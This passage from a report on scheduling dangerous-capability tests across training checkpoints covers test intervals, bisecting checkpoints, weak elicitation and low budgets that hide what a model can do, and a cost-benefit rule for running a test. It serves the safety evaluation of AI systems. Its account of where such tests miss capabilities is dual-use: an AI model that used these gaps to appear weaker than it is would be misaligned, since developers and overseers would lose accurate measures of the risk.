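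checkpoints, so the developer should test again by the sixth. A run of 20 checkpoints would need about four rounds of tests instead of 20, and the developer would recalculate the gap after each one.

The estimate of 2 points per checkpoint is weak because it usually comes from earlier runs, and the next run may be different. Some changes come early. In Muzsai and colleagues' cryptography experiment, for example, the model learned most of the required answer format in the first 50 of about 250 steps. Testing more often at the beginning would catch changes like these, but not a late jump caused by harder problems or longer tasks. A developer should therefore also test whenever it changes the training data, even if the next test isn't due.

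If a developer saves checkpoints during training, it can later find where a gain began without testing every one. If the final model is much better at hacking, the developer can test a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the gain persists once it appears, five tests are enough to locate its start among 20 checkpoints. This could show which training tasks were responsible, but it can't undo any harm that occurred while staff were using the model.

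### Weak elicitation at intermediate checkpoints

All these methods rely on a checkpoint's score reflecting what it can do. Developers usually put the most effort into prompts and tools for the version they plan to release, so the ones used on a mid-run checkpoint may suit it badly. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent's software can fail without reporting an error, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers may learn little from running a benchmark on an early-stage model that has not yet been fine-tuned.

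A small budget has the same effect. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) treats a model's score as depending on how much testers spend. It says that testers commonly report the score at the point where more spending stops helping. A developer trying to save money at 20 checkpoints will often stop well before that point. If AISI had limited each of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy to $150, at least half of its successes would have counted as failures. With a $40 limit, every run would probably have failed, since even the fastest cost about $50.

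METR also describes the reverse measurement, the lowest spending at which a model reaches a chosen score. It can show progress after the success rate has reached its maximum. Between the two Astra models, the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61%, so an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt more than twice as many attacks. The measure is undefined for a model that never reaches the chosen score, so it works best alongside the ordinary success rate.

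Using the same weak setup at every checkpoint makes the comparison fair only if the setup holds back each checkpoint equally, and a coding run may teach the model to use tools or a larger budget than the setup allows. A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed, low-budget setup at every checkpoint and also test a few checkpoints with a generous budget. If the gap between the two scores is growing, the low-budget tests are missing more and more of what the model can do.

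The Forum reports that some developers are trying to test a checkpoint near the end of a run, then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes are small. It considers these techniques unreliable for now, so developers have to allow for further capability gains after the last thorough test.

### The cost of a miss and of a needless test

Whether a test is worth its price depends on how likely it is to prevent harm. Let c be the cost of the test, L the cost of the harm, and q the chance that the test prevents it. The test is worth running if

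q × L > c

The chance q is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous, because the test must also reveal the danger, the developer must act on the result, and the harm must be one that would otherwise have happened.

Fully testing one domain in the worked example costs about $41,000. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses $1 billion as its level of damage. For harm of that size, the test is worth running if it has at least a 1 in 24,000 chance of preventing the harm. This supports the Forum's view that missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

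But the fee may be the smallest part of the cost. If the test also delays training for a week, and the delay costs the developer $10 million, the required chance rises to about 1%, which is much harder to justify at every checkpoint of an ordinary math run. Testing while training continues avoids most of this cost, but it is riskier when the danger is loss of control than when it is misuse by outsiders.

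The value of q also falls when a test is repeated. The first hacking test after a coding run might have a fair chance of finding something new, but a second test one checkpoint later would mostly repeat the first. The developer would usually prevent more harm by spending the same money on a domain that nobody had tested since the run began. Because q falls, a developer also shouldn't multiply the value of one test by 20 to justify testing every checkpoint.

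How easily a developer can correct a mistake also matters. If a company finds a missed capability in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it should tolerate many more false alarms when testing a model before publishing its weights.

An early warning is also useful before it is confirmed. In August 2026, OpenAI said that after preliminary tests of Astra it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed that rating weeks later. If the warning had been false, OpenAI would have tightened its security sooner than it needed to.
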